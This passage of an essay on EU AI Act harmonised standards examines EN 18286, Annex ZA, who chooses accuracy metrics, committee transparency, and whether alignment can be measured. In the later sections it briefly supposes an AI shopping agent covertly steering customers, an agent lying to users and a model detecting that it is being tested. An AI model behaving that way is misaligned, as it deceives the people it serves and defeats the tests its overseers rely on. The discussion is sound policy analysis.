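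Standards may also save legal fees. An interviewee at a small legal-technology firm called them the Act's central compliance tool and said that small companies face huge legal costs without them. The main alternative is to pay for an expert opinion and hope that the authority accepts it. Hacker and colleagues warn that authorities may distrust such opinions once standards exist. In that case, part of the benefit of following a standard would be avoiding a disadvantage that the standards themselves had created.

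Buying the standards costs a firm far less than the staff time needed to comply with them. A standard typically costs between €100 and €300, so the seven at the centre of the AI programme might cost €700 to €2,100, and all of the roughly 35 documents in the committee's programme might cost several thousand. After the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of free public access to harmonised standards, ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, went to court in December 2024 to protect their copyright. Companies told the researchers that complying with a single standard usually takes at least twelve months, even with outside help. At Tiplu, a machine-learning developer had already been helping to prepare for the Act for about a year and a half.

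Much of this cost is fixed, because a company with twelve employees has to understand the same clauses as one with twelve thousand. A start-up that hires a compliance officer can hire one fewer engineer. Complying with the AI Act is therefore still not cheap for small firms, though a standard makes it cheaper than it would be under the bare duty.

Legislators have tried to reduce the remaining burden. The July amendment to the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies to meet parts of the quality-management duty in a simplified way. Only the very smallest firms had this option before. The Commission must write guidelines on which parts qualify, and the simplification must not lower the level of protection. The legislators also expect the new joint standards for AI and older product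 laws to reduce legal uncertainty and spare firms duplicate tests, documents and reports.

### What EN 18286 asks of a firm

EN 18286, which supports the quality-management duty in Article 17, is the first finished text with which these arguments can be compared. In the public draft, CEN defined "quality" as a set of characteristics that fulfils regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The word is slightly misleading because under ISO 9001, the best-known quality-management standard, quality includes meeting customers' expectations.

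CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a law firm's guide to that draft, indicates what following it would involve. The recruitment company would first list the legal requirements that apply to its software and turn them into specific system requirements. It might decide, for example, that the rate at which the software wrongly rejects qualified women must be no more than two percentage points above the rate for qualified men. It would write a test plan with acceptance criteria, run the tests under reproducible conditions, record the results and have somebody approve the requirements before the first sale. It would also check its suppliers and control later changes to the software.

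After the sale, the company would have to look actively for problems, using logs, complaints and customer feedback, and set thresholds that trigger a correction. It would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within ten if somebody died and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. An inspector could usefully demand these things, and they are more specific to individual AI systems than a general management standard would be. CMS point out that the drafters organised the text around the conformity of each system, whereas ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 start from the organisation.

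But the company chose the two percentage points itself. The draft defines quality objectives as measurable goals that the provider sets, and effectiveness as the extent to which the provider carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. A firm with unambitious plans can therefore count as effective. As a safeguard, the draft defines validation as checking that the specified requirements are adequate for the system's intended purpose. An assessor could ask why two points is adequate and ten is not, but she would need some basis outside EN 18286 to answer.

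### What Annex ZA covers

The table in Annex ZA, which maps clauses to the law, has 19 rows in the final standard. The drafters' remarks below come from a commercial vendor's row-by-row listing of the table. They are consistent with the public draft, the Act and CMS's summary of the draft table, although the summary does not reproduce any remarks.

Article 17 first requires a quality management system that "ensures compliance" with the whole Act. According to the remark in the row for this duty, following EN 18286 does not by itself ensure that compliance. The draft similarly listed compliance with the quality management rules and compliance with the essential requirements as separate parts of a firm's strategy. The recruitment company could therefore be presumed to have a compliant quality system without its software being presumed accurate or fair.

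Article 17 requires the quality system to include the risk management system described in Article 9, and the row on risk management provides coverage only if the firm also meets Article 9. The row therefore does not cover a firm that has an orderly procedure for assessing risks but inadequate measures against discrimination. The inspector must again argue over what "appropriate" means, though she can now use the firm's own risk file to make her case.

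The drafters marked Article 17(2) to (4) as not covered. This gap is fairly minor because paragraphs 3 and 4 mostly offer firms another way to comply, which leaves little for a standard to specify. Paragraph 3 lets firms that already need a quality system under another product law, such as makers of medical devices, add the AI elements to it. Paragraph 4 treats financial institutions that follow their own governance rules as having met most of the duty. The bank N26 told Hacker and colleagues that it already had a quality system under German banking rules.

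Paragraph 2, which matters more, lets providers scale the quality system to their size, provided they keep the rigour and level of protection that the Act requires. The draft was also meant to allow for a provider's size. But if the twelve-person company trims its procedures, it gets no presumption that it has trimmed them by the right amount. Smaller companies most need legal certainty but have the least of it here, at least until the Commission publishes its guidelines for them.

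Consulting the people an AI system affects is only a recommendation. Standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and only meeting the requirements can give a company a presumption of conformity. The draft put the procedures for consulting people about fundamental rights in an informative annex, and CMS describe the text as encouraging consultation from the first design to the final tests. A company can skip the consultation and keep whatever presumption it has.

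This omission is more serious than the missing paragraphs. Rejected applicants might know something that the company's tests had missed, for example that the software marks down people who have taken time off to care for a relative. Consulting them could provide an independent measurement, or at least the beginnings of one, but the standard leaves consultation optional. Monitoring after sale partly makes up for this, because the draft requires it and includes complaints as a source, but applicants who never learn that software rejected them will not complain.

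### Two readings of the same table

Defenders say these remarks answer the charge that the standard displaces the duty. The drafters stated in the document itself that a firm can follow every clause without complying with the Act. They tied the risk-management row to Article 9 and listed the paragraphs they had left out. An authority can use Annex ZA as a list of open questions, and a firm that reads it can't reasonably believe its work is finished. The drafting is candid compared with the loose definition of a subsidiary that British companies exploited in the 1980s.

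Critics can accept all of that and still object that the covered rows contain mostly procedures and records. They also doubt that the remarks will reach the people who rely on the standard. Customers will see a certificate or a line in a tender, and few will buy the standard to read a table at the back. Most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves, so the Act does not require such a certificate, but companies may well want a private one for marketing.

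The evidence favours the critics, though it is indirect. Soeder told the interviewers that customers still had little expertise in buying AI under the Act. People who promote the standard also tend to describe it more generously than its drafters did. The online shop that carries CEN's draft advertises EN 18286 as a way to ensure that AI systems "are compliant throughout their life cycle" and invites readers to get certified. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* promises consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), a notice from the British standards body, is more cautious, describing a structured framework that helps firms manage AI systems in line with Article 17.

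Auditors are less likely than customers to overlook Annex ZA, and CMS expects them and the authorities to use it when they check a firm's files. Auditors will still spend most of their time on documents. CMS advises companies to run mock audits that concentrate on documentation, supplier files, change logs and incident reports. This is ordinary legal advice, and a mock audit may well expose a real weakness. The company may also be spending money only to do better in the audit, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which. Studies of older management-system certificates can show whether certified firms get better results, but no such studies exist yet for EN 18286.

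### Why one standard is not enough

Defenders also reply that nobody designed EN 18286 to work alone. It sets out how a firm should organise its work, and other standards are supposed to specify what the work must achieve. Nannini and colleagues list seven main standards, including EN 18286, and CMS explain how the draft, prEN 18286, connects them.

| Standard | Subject | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
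| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 |
| prEN 18283 | Management of bias | 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |

Several supporting documents deal with narrower technical matters, such as how to keep logs or how to evaluate software that processes language or images.

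Suppose the recruitment company used the whole suite. The risk standard would help it identify discrimination as a risk and judge how serious it was. The dataset standard would apply to the past applications the software learned from, and the bias standard would apply to the search for unfair differences between groups. The accuracy standard would help the company test whether the software picks suitable people. EN 18286 would require it to make somebody responsible for each of these tasks and to record the results. The assessor who wondered why two percentage points was adequate might then find an answer in one of the other documents.

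With EN 18286 alone, the company has to find its own method for each job. The draft allows it to use cited standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solutions, as long as they achieve compliance with each essential requirement. According to CMS, the company must justify choosing either of the last two and record any gaps. An inspector can then challenge the company's written reasoning, but she still has no agreed benchmark to judge it against.

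Even when all the standards are finished, firms will be able to follow one without the others. A standard can make another one mandatory for its users through a normative reference, but EN 18286 had none in its public draft. Leon Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, writes that the drafters avoided them deliberately, to leave firms free to choose their technical methods. This helps companies with unusual technology, but a customer will not be able to tell from an EN 18286 certificate whether the firm used the accuracy standard, the bias standard or a method of its own.

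The suite may also be slow to catch up with new kinds of AI. Nannini and colleagues found that recent research on attacks against AI agents came too late for the drafting of the cybersecurity standard, and that the January 2026 working documents did not yet reflect it. The drafters had recognised that agents pose distinct problems and could still have added the findings later. But even if the standard lags slightly behind known attacks, a firm that follows it will get the same presumption of conformity as long as the Commission keeps the standard's citation in place.

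How much the suite helps the defenders' case depends on what its unfinished standards contain. Once the Commission cites the risk standard, prEN 18228, a firm will be able to meet the condition in the risk-management row of Annex ZA largely by following it. If that standard also consists mainly of procedures, the firm will simply rely on a different set of records and will still make the final judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standards on bias, accuracy and robustness would then have to supply tests that an AI system can fail.

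## The view that the fault lies in who chooses the measure

If the unfinished standards are to include tests that an AI system can fail, somebody has to decide what counts as failing. Some legal scholars think the main problem arises in this decision, before any firm can game the standard. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and an "acceptable" remaining risk. These words leave open how much harm people should put up with and who should bear it, and an unelected committee now has to decide.

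### A private committee with a public job

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) made this argument in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, soon after the Commission proposed the law. They called CEN and CENELEC arguably the law's most important actors, although the draft did not mention either body. In their view, firms would in practice follow the standards, so the real rule-making would probably happen in the committee that wrote them.

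Product standards have always involved value judgements. Those for trampolines and chemistry sets, for example, set how much risk to children is tolerable. But the AI Act also covers fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, on which people disagree far more than they do about physical safety. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought this might lead courts to strike down the whole system. Under the Meroni doctrine, which dates from a 1958 case, the Commission may not freely delegate its rule-making power to outside bodies. The system depends on treating standards as private documents that courts cannot review, and the more the courts treat them as rules, the more the delegation looks unlawful. Only one AI standard has been cited so far, so this remains a prediction.

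Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, doubt that even a well-intentioned committee could write adequate standards for fundamental rights. An inspector can observe and measure the danger from a chemical or a machine, but a court deciding whether someone has violated a fundamental right looks at the particular circumstances and asks whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. Most drafters are engineers and computer scientists with little training in this kind of reasoning. When Smuha and Yeung helped to pilot an earlier EU checklist for trustworthy AI, most respondents were mystified that they had to consider fundamental rights at all.

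They may slightly overstate the contrast. A number is not enough to decide whether a hiring system discriminates unlawfully, but it can measure how much more often the system rejects qualified women than qualified men, which is surely relevant. The harder problem is deciding which number to use and how large a value to allow.

### How a metric settles whose errors count

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the example of software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in pictures of moles. Melanoma is rare, so software that calls every mole harmless will nearly always be right.

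Suppose a hospital tests three programs on 10,000 moles, of which 100 are melanomas. Accuracy is the share of moles that a program classifies correctly, and recall is the share of melanomas that it finds.

| Program | Melanomas missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 99.2% | 70% |
| B | 5 | 395 | 96.0% | 95% |
| C (calls every mole harmless) | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 0% |

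If a standard requires 98% accuracy, A and C pass and B fails, even though C never finds a cancer. If it requires 90% recall instead, only B passes. Both metrics are common, and the hospital has calculated both correctly.

B finds 25 more melanomas than A and raises 345 more false alarms, or about 14 for each extra cancer. Choosing B makes sense only if missing a melanoma is at least 14 times as bad as sending a healthy person to a specialist. The accuracy metric treats the two errors as equally bad. Most patients would probably prefer B, while a health service short of dermatologists might hesitate. Statistics cannot settle this disagreement, and some people reject the idea of an exchange rate between deaths and wasted appointments.

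Setting the threshold requires a similar judgement. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that software replacing a dermatologist's check-ups should do better than dermatologists, whereas software that only helps a family doctor might not need to. The errors may also fall mostly on one group. Suppose that ten of the 100 melanomas are in patients with dark skin, and that these ten include all five that B misses. B still has a recall of 95%, but it finds only half the cancers in this group. The Act makes providers document accuracy for particular groups, but it does not require every group to reach the same threshold.

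### When the committee leaves the choice to the firm

The committee may decline to make these choices. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard, prEN 18229-2, to describe how to select and validate metrics and what to document, but to leave the choice of metrics and thresholds to providers. They cite the legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who observe that European standards bodies usually avoid hard value questions. Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis that includes interviews with JTC 21 experts, similarly reports that the standards bodies avoid controversy by keeping their texts so general that the texts risk repeating the law and older ethics charters. The drafts may have become more specific since the thesis was last updated in March 2025.

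This changes the complaint of Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who feared that a private committee would decide too much. If the committee decides too little, the provider decides instead, and the provider is no more answerable to the public and has more money at stake. The maker of program A can choose accuracy as its measure and write a paragraph to justify it. EN 18286 already works roughly this way, since the recruitment company in the earlier example sets its own limit of two percentage points.

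The proposed remedies would leave the choice of measure with different people. Gornet wants standards for particular uses, because these could contain definite requirements. A standard for skin-cancer software could set a minimum recall, for example, but the committee would still have to choose it. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) for laws substantive enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation. That would return the choice to elected politicians, who were slow to agree on technical detail before 1985.

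Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt favour "ethical disclosure by default", and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also want providers to document the value judgements behind their metrics. Disclosure seems the most practical of the proposals. A hospital could see that A's maker had treated a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, and buy B instead. Patients would still depend on someone at the hospital reading the document.

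### Who sits on the committee

Gornet writes that large multinational companies are over-represented in the standards bodies. Their experts tend to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society struggle to find the time and money to take part and are often frustrated. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that a few large technology companies dominate the work.

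The European Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Both accounts could be right, because a headcount is a poor measure of influence if an academic fits the work around her teaching while a company sends a team. Some of the independents may also be consultants with corporate clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name the clients they represent.

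Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. The questionnaire results are on a restricted platform, where the membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it held no official statistics on whom the experts represent. Under the standards bodies' code of conduct, experts who repeat remarks that aren't in a meeting's official minutes must not reveal the speaker or the speaker's employer without consent.

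*Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper from Germany's Weizenbaum Institute, blames the imbalance partly on weak legal duties. Article 40(3) says that participants "shall seek" balanced representation, so they have to try but need not succeed. The Commission also sent its first request in 2023, before even this rule applied. The paper recommends a stronger role for civil society in drafting, compulsory outside audits, and audits that involve affected communities. Two of its nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, which could gain business from compulsory audits. The paper relies on earlier legal scholarship about who dominates the committee, so it adds little new evidence on that question.

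Public-interest groups do take part. The consumer group ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and a representative of the European Trade Union Confederation chairs a task group on inclusiveness. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on the risk and quality-management standards. The Commission pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, though these sums cover standards work on every subject.

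The Commission argues that drafting requires industry's technical knowledge, and that the conflict-of-interest rules it applies to its own expert groups would shut out firms that make AI. This is a good reason to let those firms take part, but a much weaker one for keeping their names from the public.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. She accepted an important part of the critique in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry that September, writing that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and rights as well as technical ones.

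The Commission replied that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman was not satisfied, and her letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, named the missing minutes and membership lists as important unresolved issues. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled on access to finished standards but not on access to the documents used to prepare them.

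In November 2026 the European Ombudsman closed the inquiry without finding maladministration. She credited the Commission with taking concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and trying to involve more of civil society, but urged more openness. An inquiry into maladministration was never likely to answer the political question of whether a private committee should make these choices.

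### What the safeguards can catch

Defenders reply that the committee does not make the final decision. A draft goes through national delegations, a public enquiry and a members' vote before it is adopted, though the most delayed drafts can now skip the vote.

The Commission then reviews the text. For other standards it has used outside consultants, but for AI it relies on its own staff, who work from the consultants' checklist. Seven officials are registered as observers of JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard, or write common specifications if a standard neglects fundamental rights.

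They are less suited to catching a contestable choice of metric. The Commission says it may not interfere with technical content that matches the legal requirements. The choice between accuracy and recall is technical content, and either could pass for a measure of "appropriate" accuracy. The checklist calls for clear, reproducible and appropriate tests. A competent reviewer would surely reject a test that program C can pass. If the committee added a rule that excluded C but still favoured A over B, she would have much less reason to object, because reasonable people differ on the choice between A and B. Common specifications would let a public body choose the metric, though it might choose the same one.

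### Honest firms and bad measures

This diagnosis differs from Goodhart's law in both the problem it identifies and the remedy it implies. Suppose the standard demands 98% accuracy and the maker of program A is honest. The firm never looks at the test pictures in advance, and the program performs in hospitals exactly as it did in the test. An independent laboratory would confirm its accuracy score. Program A still misses 30 of every 100 melanomas. Patients need a different measure, because secret test data and higher fines would change nothing when the firm has not cheated.

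Suppose that patients, doctors and elected politicians agree on a better measure, which requires 90% recall, a limit on false alarms and a separate pass for each skin colour. A firm could still train its software on pictures very like those in the test and sell a product that misses cancers photographed in poor light. Choosing the measure fairly does not prevent this. An independent measurement would help, provided that somebody had chosen sensibly what to measure.

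In the earlier model of a firm with two kinds of effort, the duty was ten units of real effort. Veale, Yeung and the others ask who decided what counts as real effort. A regulator could stop all test-only effort and still get ten units of effort directed at the wrong thing.

### Firms that help write the test

The two problems combine when a firm that must pass the test also helps to write it. Smuha and Yeung observe that companies have traditionally used their market share to promote standards that suit their own products and ways of working. The maker of program A could do so without acting improperly, by telling the committee, truthfully, that accuracy is familiar, simple and easy to verify. If the committee agreed, A would already comply, and the maker of B would have to redesign its program even though B finds more cancers. The engineers who argued for accuracy might sincerely believe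 in it, because they built A with that metric in mind.

A firm could also support a test because it knows how to game it. In the model, the firm would be choosing a high g, the amount by which a unit of test-only effort raises the result. The evidence about teams and budgets indicates that large firms have the opportunity to influence such choices, but not that any of them has steered JTC 21 towards a particular metric. The unpublished minutes would be the obvious place to look for evidence of that.

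If the standards stay general, a firm can choose a favourable measure without joining the committee. It can score its software on several metrics and then write a justification for whichever one looks best. The draft of EN 18286 offers some protection because it requires the firm to put acceptance criteria in its test plan, but the firm can still make a few trial runs before it writes the plan.

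## The view that no presumption should attach to what nobody can measure

The hospital that compared programs for spotting melanoma could find out how many cancers each had missed, whichever metric the committee chose, because a biopsy shows whether a mole is cancerous. Some properties have no known equivalent of a biopsy. A fourth view of harmonised standards holds that the law should not attach a presumption of conformity to these properties at all. A rebuttable presumption is fair as long as authorities have some means of rebutting it, and they have none if only the standard's own test can detect the property. Most of the reasoning behind this view comes from people who study measurement in physics and psychology, few of whom had regulation in mind.

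### Noise, injuries and rigidity

Some properties are easier than others to check with an independent measurement that could contradict the standard's. Lawnmower noise is easy to check. A standard might prescribe one microphone at a set distance, but an inspector who distrusts the result can move the microphone, use another type or measure the vibration of the casing. If the manufacturer has designed a mower that is quiet only at the prescribed distance, the other readings will show it.

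Nobody can observe injuries from a ladder before anyone has climbed it. Loading the rungs with weights gives a prediction, and hospital records later show how accurate it was. Those records are also an independent check, but they come after people have fallen, and they work poorly if the harm is rare, slow to appear or hard to trace to the product.

Many psychological traits cannot be checked, even after a delay. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a psychologist who wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a test drawing are compulsively rigid. She compares her results with a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so neither method can be used to correct the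 other. Cronbach and Meehl call such a trait a construct, an attribute that researchers postulate and assume a test reflects.

### Why alignment is hard to place

Alignment is more like rigidity than noise, partly because people mean different things by it. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that a system is aligned only with particular people, and only to some degree. An AI shopping agent that steers customers towards the shop's own brand is well aligned with the shop but badly aligned with the customers. LaCroix thinks the idea of a complex system being aligned with everyone in every respect is incoherent.

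Even when everyone agrees that only the customer's interests count, the customer cannot see why the agent chose a product. If she is sure that the agent steered her, she may still be unable to prove it to a court or regulator, a problem economists call non-verifiability.

Existing tests are of limited help. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, reports that only about half came with any argument that they validly measured something important. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds that more than half rested on a contested definition or no definition at all. These benchmarks covered all sorts of abilities, many of them easier to define than alignment. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that no finite set of behavioural tests can determine whether a model is aligned.

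Incidents provide some independent evidence. If the shopping agent spends a customer's rent money on garden furniture, the failure is obvious without a standard. But the agent may have misread an instruction, or the payment software may have failed, and neither would show that the agent tends to act against the customer. Quiet steering might never cause an incident. Alignment is therefore a little like ladder safety when failures are serious and obvious, but otherwise it is like compulsive rigidity.

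### How a rebuttable presumption stops being rebuttable

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every known gauge broke down, so he had to work out how to tell what pressure he had reached. In 1927 he concluded that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations people use to measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes how this idea, operationalism, won over many psychologists but later lost the support of most philosophers. Donald Gillies objected that if the method of measurement defines the concept, it makes no sense to ask whether the method is valid, because it is valid automatically.

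Suppose a future standard tests shopping agents on 200 scripted purchases and counts an agent as aligned if it follows the customer's wishes in at least 190. No other measure exists, so buyers, sellers and officials start to use "aligned" to mean that an agent has passed. An inspector suspects that one agent steers its customers. Rerunning the 200 purchases would expose a seller that never met the standard, but this seller passed honestly. She collects complaints, and the seller replies that they measure satisfaction, not alignment. It can make the same objection to any other evidence. Her authority has the burden of disproving conformity, so the seller wins. In practice nobody can rebut the presumption, although the law still allows it.

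This view's weak point is that it changes the meaning of "alignment". Bridgman admitted in 1938 that his definition went too far when taken out of context. People mean more by alignment than a score of 190, just as they mean more by length than what a ruler shows. If customers found that an agent with a perfect score had been lying to them, they would conclude that the test was bad. EU law also keeps the duty separate from the standard, so a product can in theory meet one and breach the other.

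But the argument works even if the meaning of "aligned" does not change, because the authority's lack of evidence is enough to support it. The case against the presumption is then only as strong as the claim that discoveries like the customers' are rare.

### Larger, harder to see, harder to correct

People who say that the compliance gap "gets worse" for a property nobody can measure may mean that the gap grows, becomes harder to see or becomes harder to correct, and the argument doesn't support all three claims equally.

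The gap is almost by definition harder to see, because revealing it takes an independent measurement. Serious incidents, whistleblowers and leaked documents may still expose part of it.

The gap is therefore also harder to correct, for the most part. An authority cannot prove a shortfall that it cannot detect, and the Commission would need some reason to withdraw a citation. But experts can sometimes tell that a test is bad from its design. If the 200 scripted purchases leaked onto the internet, the committee could replace them without measuring the alignment of any agent.

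The gap does not necessarily grow when nobody can measure the property. In the earlier model of a firm with two kinds of effort, a test that is hard to game leaves only a small gap even if nobody can check the result. An argument that the gap grows also has to assume that firms can easily game the test and that an independent check would have restrained them. Both assumptions seem plausible for alignment, but they need evidence about firms and tests. Nobody can directly confirm that the gap grows, because observing its size requires the missing measurement, so the evidence has to come from properties that people have been able to measure.

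The argument does give a good reason to expect a gap to last longer. If a committee gets a noise test wrong, someone with another microphone may well notice within a few years. An equally bad mistake in an alignment test could persist through several generations of AI systems, and the harm would add up even if the gap never grew.

### What psychologists do instead

Cronbach and Meehl suggested that psychologists test a trait that lacks an agreed measure by deriving many different predictions from a theory of the trait and checking them all. In an invented example, students who score higher on an anxiety test have sweatier palms when they hear that they have failed an exam, and their friends think they are more tense. The scores have almost no relation to social class or career plans. No single result proves that the test measures anxiety, but together they make it hard to believe that it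 measures something else, such as academic ambition.

A way to detect gaming predates Goodhart's paper by twenty years. If coaching raises pupils' test scores and also improves their thinking at school, the test may still be a good measure of intellect, but if it raises only the scores, the test is a poor one. This check works only if somebody can observe the schoolwork.

This approach works only if the people who use the test share a theory of the trait. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if one person takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one of them that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the other that it doesn't. An AI developer and a consumer group could easily disagree about alignment in the same way.

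Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, added that the methods must differ. They define reliability as agreement between two very similar attempts to measure the same trait, and validity as agreement between two very different ones. One of their examples is a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty and other traits through classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings for honesty correlated at only 0.12 with the word-association scores for honesty. The classmates were probably reporting a general impression of each child more than any separate trait.

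Tests of AI models could go wrong in the same way. If a test of honesty and a test of harmlessness both reward a cautious tone, a cautious-sounding model will do well on both, and the agreement will look like evidence of alignment. Repeating the tests would not expose the problem. Under the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, tests should be reproducible, which secures reliability, and appropriate, which is much harder to check. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, warns that a benchmark can yield the same score every time and still cover too little of what it is supposed to measure.

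Using independent testers does not help enough either. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about outside evaluators' qualifications and independence, held by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Outside evaluators can stop a firm from misreporting its results, but if they run the same test as the firm, they will reproduce the test's flaws.

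### The thermometer as a counterexample

The best reply to this view is that people built and standardised thermometers long before they understood temperature. Hasok Chang, a philosopher and historian of science, describes this history in a 2004 book, and NYU's lecture notes, *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce many of his figures.

In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked thermometers by his own standard. Later makers set 0 and 100 at the freezing and boiling points of water, but thermometers filled with different liquids still disagreed between those points. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26. To tell which was right, somebody had to know how each liquid expanded as the temperature rose, and nobody could measure that without already having a correct thermometer. Validating a test of alignment is circular in much the same way.

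In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault got around the problem by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with ordinary glass read 354°C and one made with crystal read 360.5°C. Air thermometers passed, as two filled with air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340°C. Regnault needed no theory of heat for this test, so it didn't rely on the leading theories from earlier in the century, which had wrongly treated heat as a material substance.

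Comparing methods could also expose a bad scale. Josiah Wedgwood, the English potter, measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his conversion to Fahrenheit gave 21,877 degrees for one furnace. The methods his critics preferred were no better established, but Chang, quoted in the NYU notes, says their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Scientists use a crude instrument to build a better one, then use that one to correct their original ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that this circularity is not vicious, because the concept and the instruments improve together. A committee could therefore standardise a rough test of alignment now and expect later tests to correct it.

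This is a strong argument for publishing tests, but a much weaker one for attaching a presumption of conformity to them. Regnault could discredit mercury because he had other thermometers to compare it with, and nobody had a legal reason to ignore them. A firm that already has a presumption has little reason to pay for a second test of a different kind. Regnault's experiments also came about 150 years after Halley's complaint.

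Agreement between instruments can mislead if they all share the same bias. Regnault's method also relies on what Chang calls the principle of single value, which holds that a real physical property has only one value in a given situation. If two thermometers in the same bath disagree, at least one must be wrong. If LaCroix is right, two tests of a shopping agent may disagree because one is based on the shop's interests and the other on the customer's, and both may be correct. Experts could solve this by deciding whose interests count before they compare the tests, but that reopens the dispute over who chooses the measure. Unlike a bath of water, an AI model may also be able to detect that somebody is testing it.

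### Splitting alignment into parts

Perhaps nobody needs to measure alignment as a whole. Some philosophers say poverty has too many sides for a single scale and that people should use several measures, depending on their purpose. A committee could likewise require the shopping agent to keep within a spending limit, disclose any commission and stop when the customer tells it to. An inspector can check these against bank records, the shop's contracts and server logs, none of which depend on the standard's own tests. Article 40(1) would allow this, because the presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the legal requirement.

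This seems the most useful of the replies, provided that nobody treats the parts as the whole. Cronbach and Meehl observe that a list of tests is only a list until somebody sums it up under one name. That person is then guessing that untested behaviour will resemble tested behaviour. A seller who advertises an agent as "aligned" because it passed a standard's three tests for spending, disclosure and stopping is making this guess, although the standard itself does not depend on it.

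Splitting will also work better for some systems than for others. LaCroix finds alignment fairly tractable when a system has a precise aim and affects few people directly, as with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Alignment gets harder as systems become more general and reach more people who want different things from them. Some of the parts may not be visible in the model at all. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that current benchmarks largely miss how well a system is aligned once people are using it.

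### Where alignment could enter EU law

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act do not mention alignment, and neither do the ten areas for standards in the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But some of those areas come close. Human oversight concerns whether people can step in when a system goes wrong, and accuracy, as the Commission broadly defines it, is not far from alignment with the designer's intentions. If a standard in one of these areas includes a narrow test of how a system pursues its goals, a presumption could attach to part of alignment without anyone having debated whether it should.

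The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 addresses alignment more explicitly. It covers loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It also covers model propensities, or what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, including misalignment with human intent. But following the code does not give a firm a presumption of conformity.

Article 40(2), in the text on ai-act-law.eu, provides for the Commission to request standards on general-purpose models "as applicable". Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to try out the code first and that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030. The Commission does not appear to have requested any such standards since then. For now, EU law therefore does roughly what opponents of the presumption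 want, though apparently for a different reason.

### Procedures, and the cost of waiting

Without the presumption, an authority could reject any model it disliked, because a firm can't prove that its model is aligned if nobody can measure alignment. When the presumption applies, the authority has to prove that the model isn't aligned, which is equally impossible, so the firm always wins.

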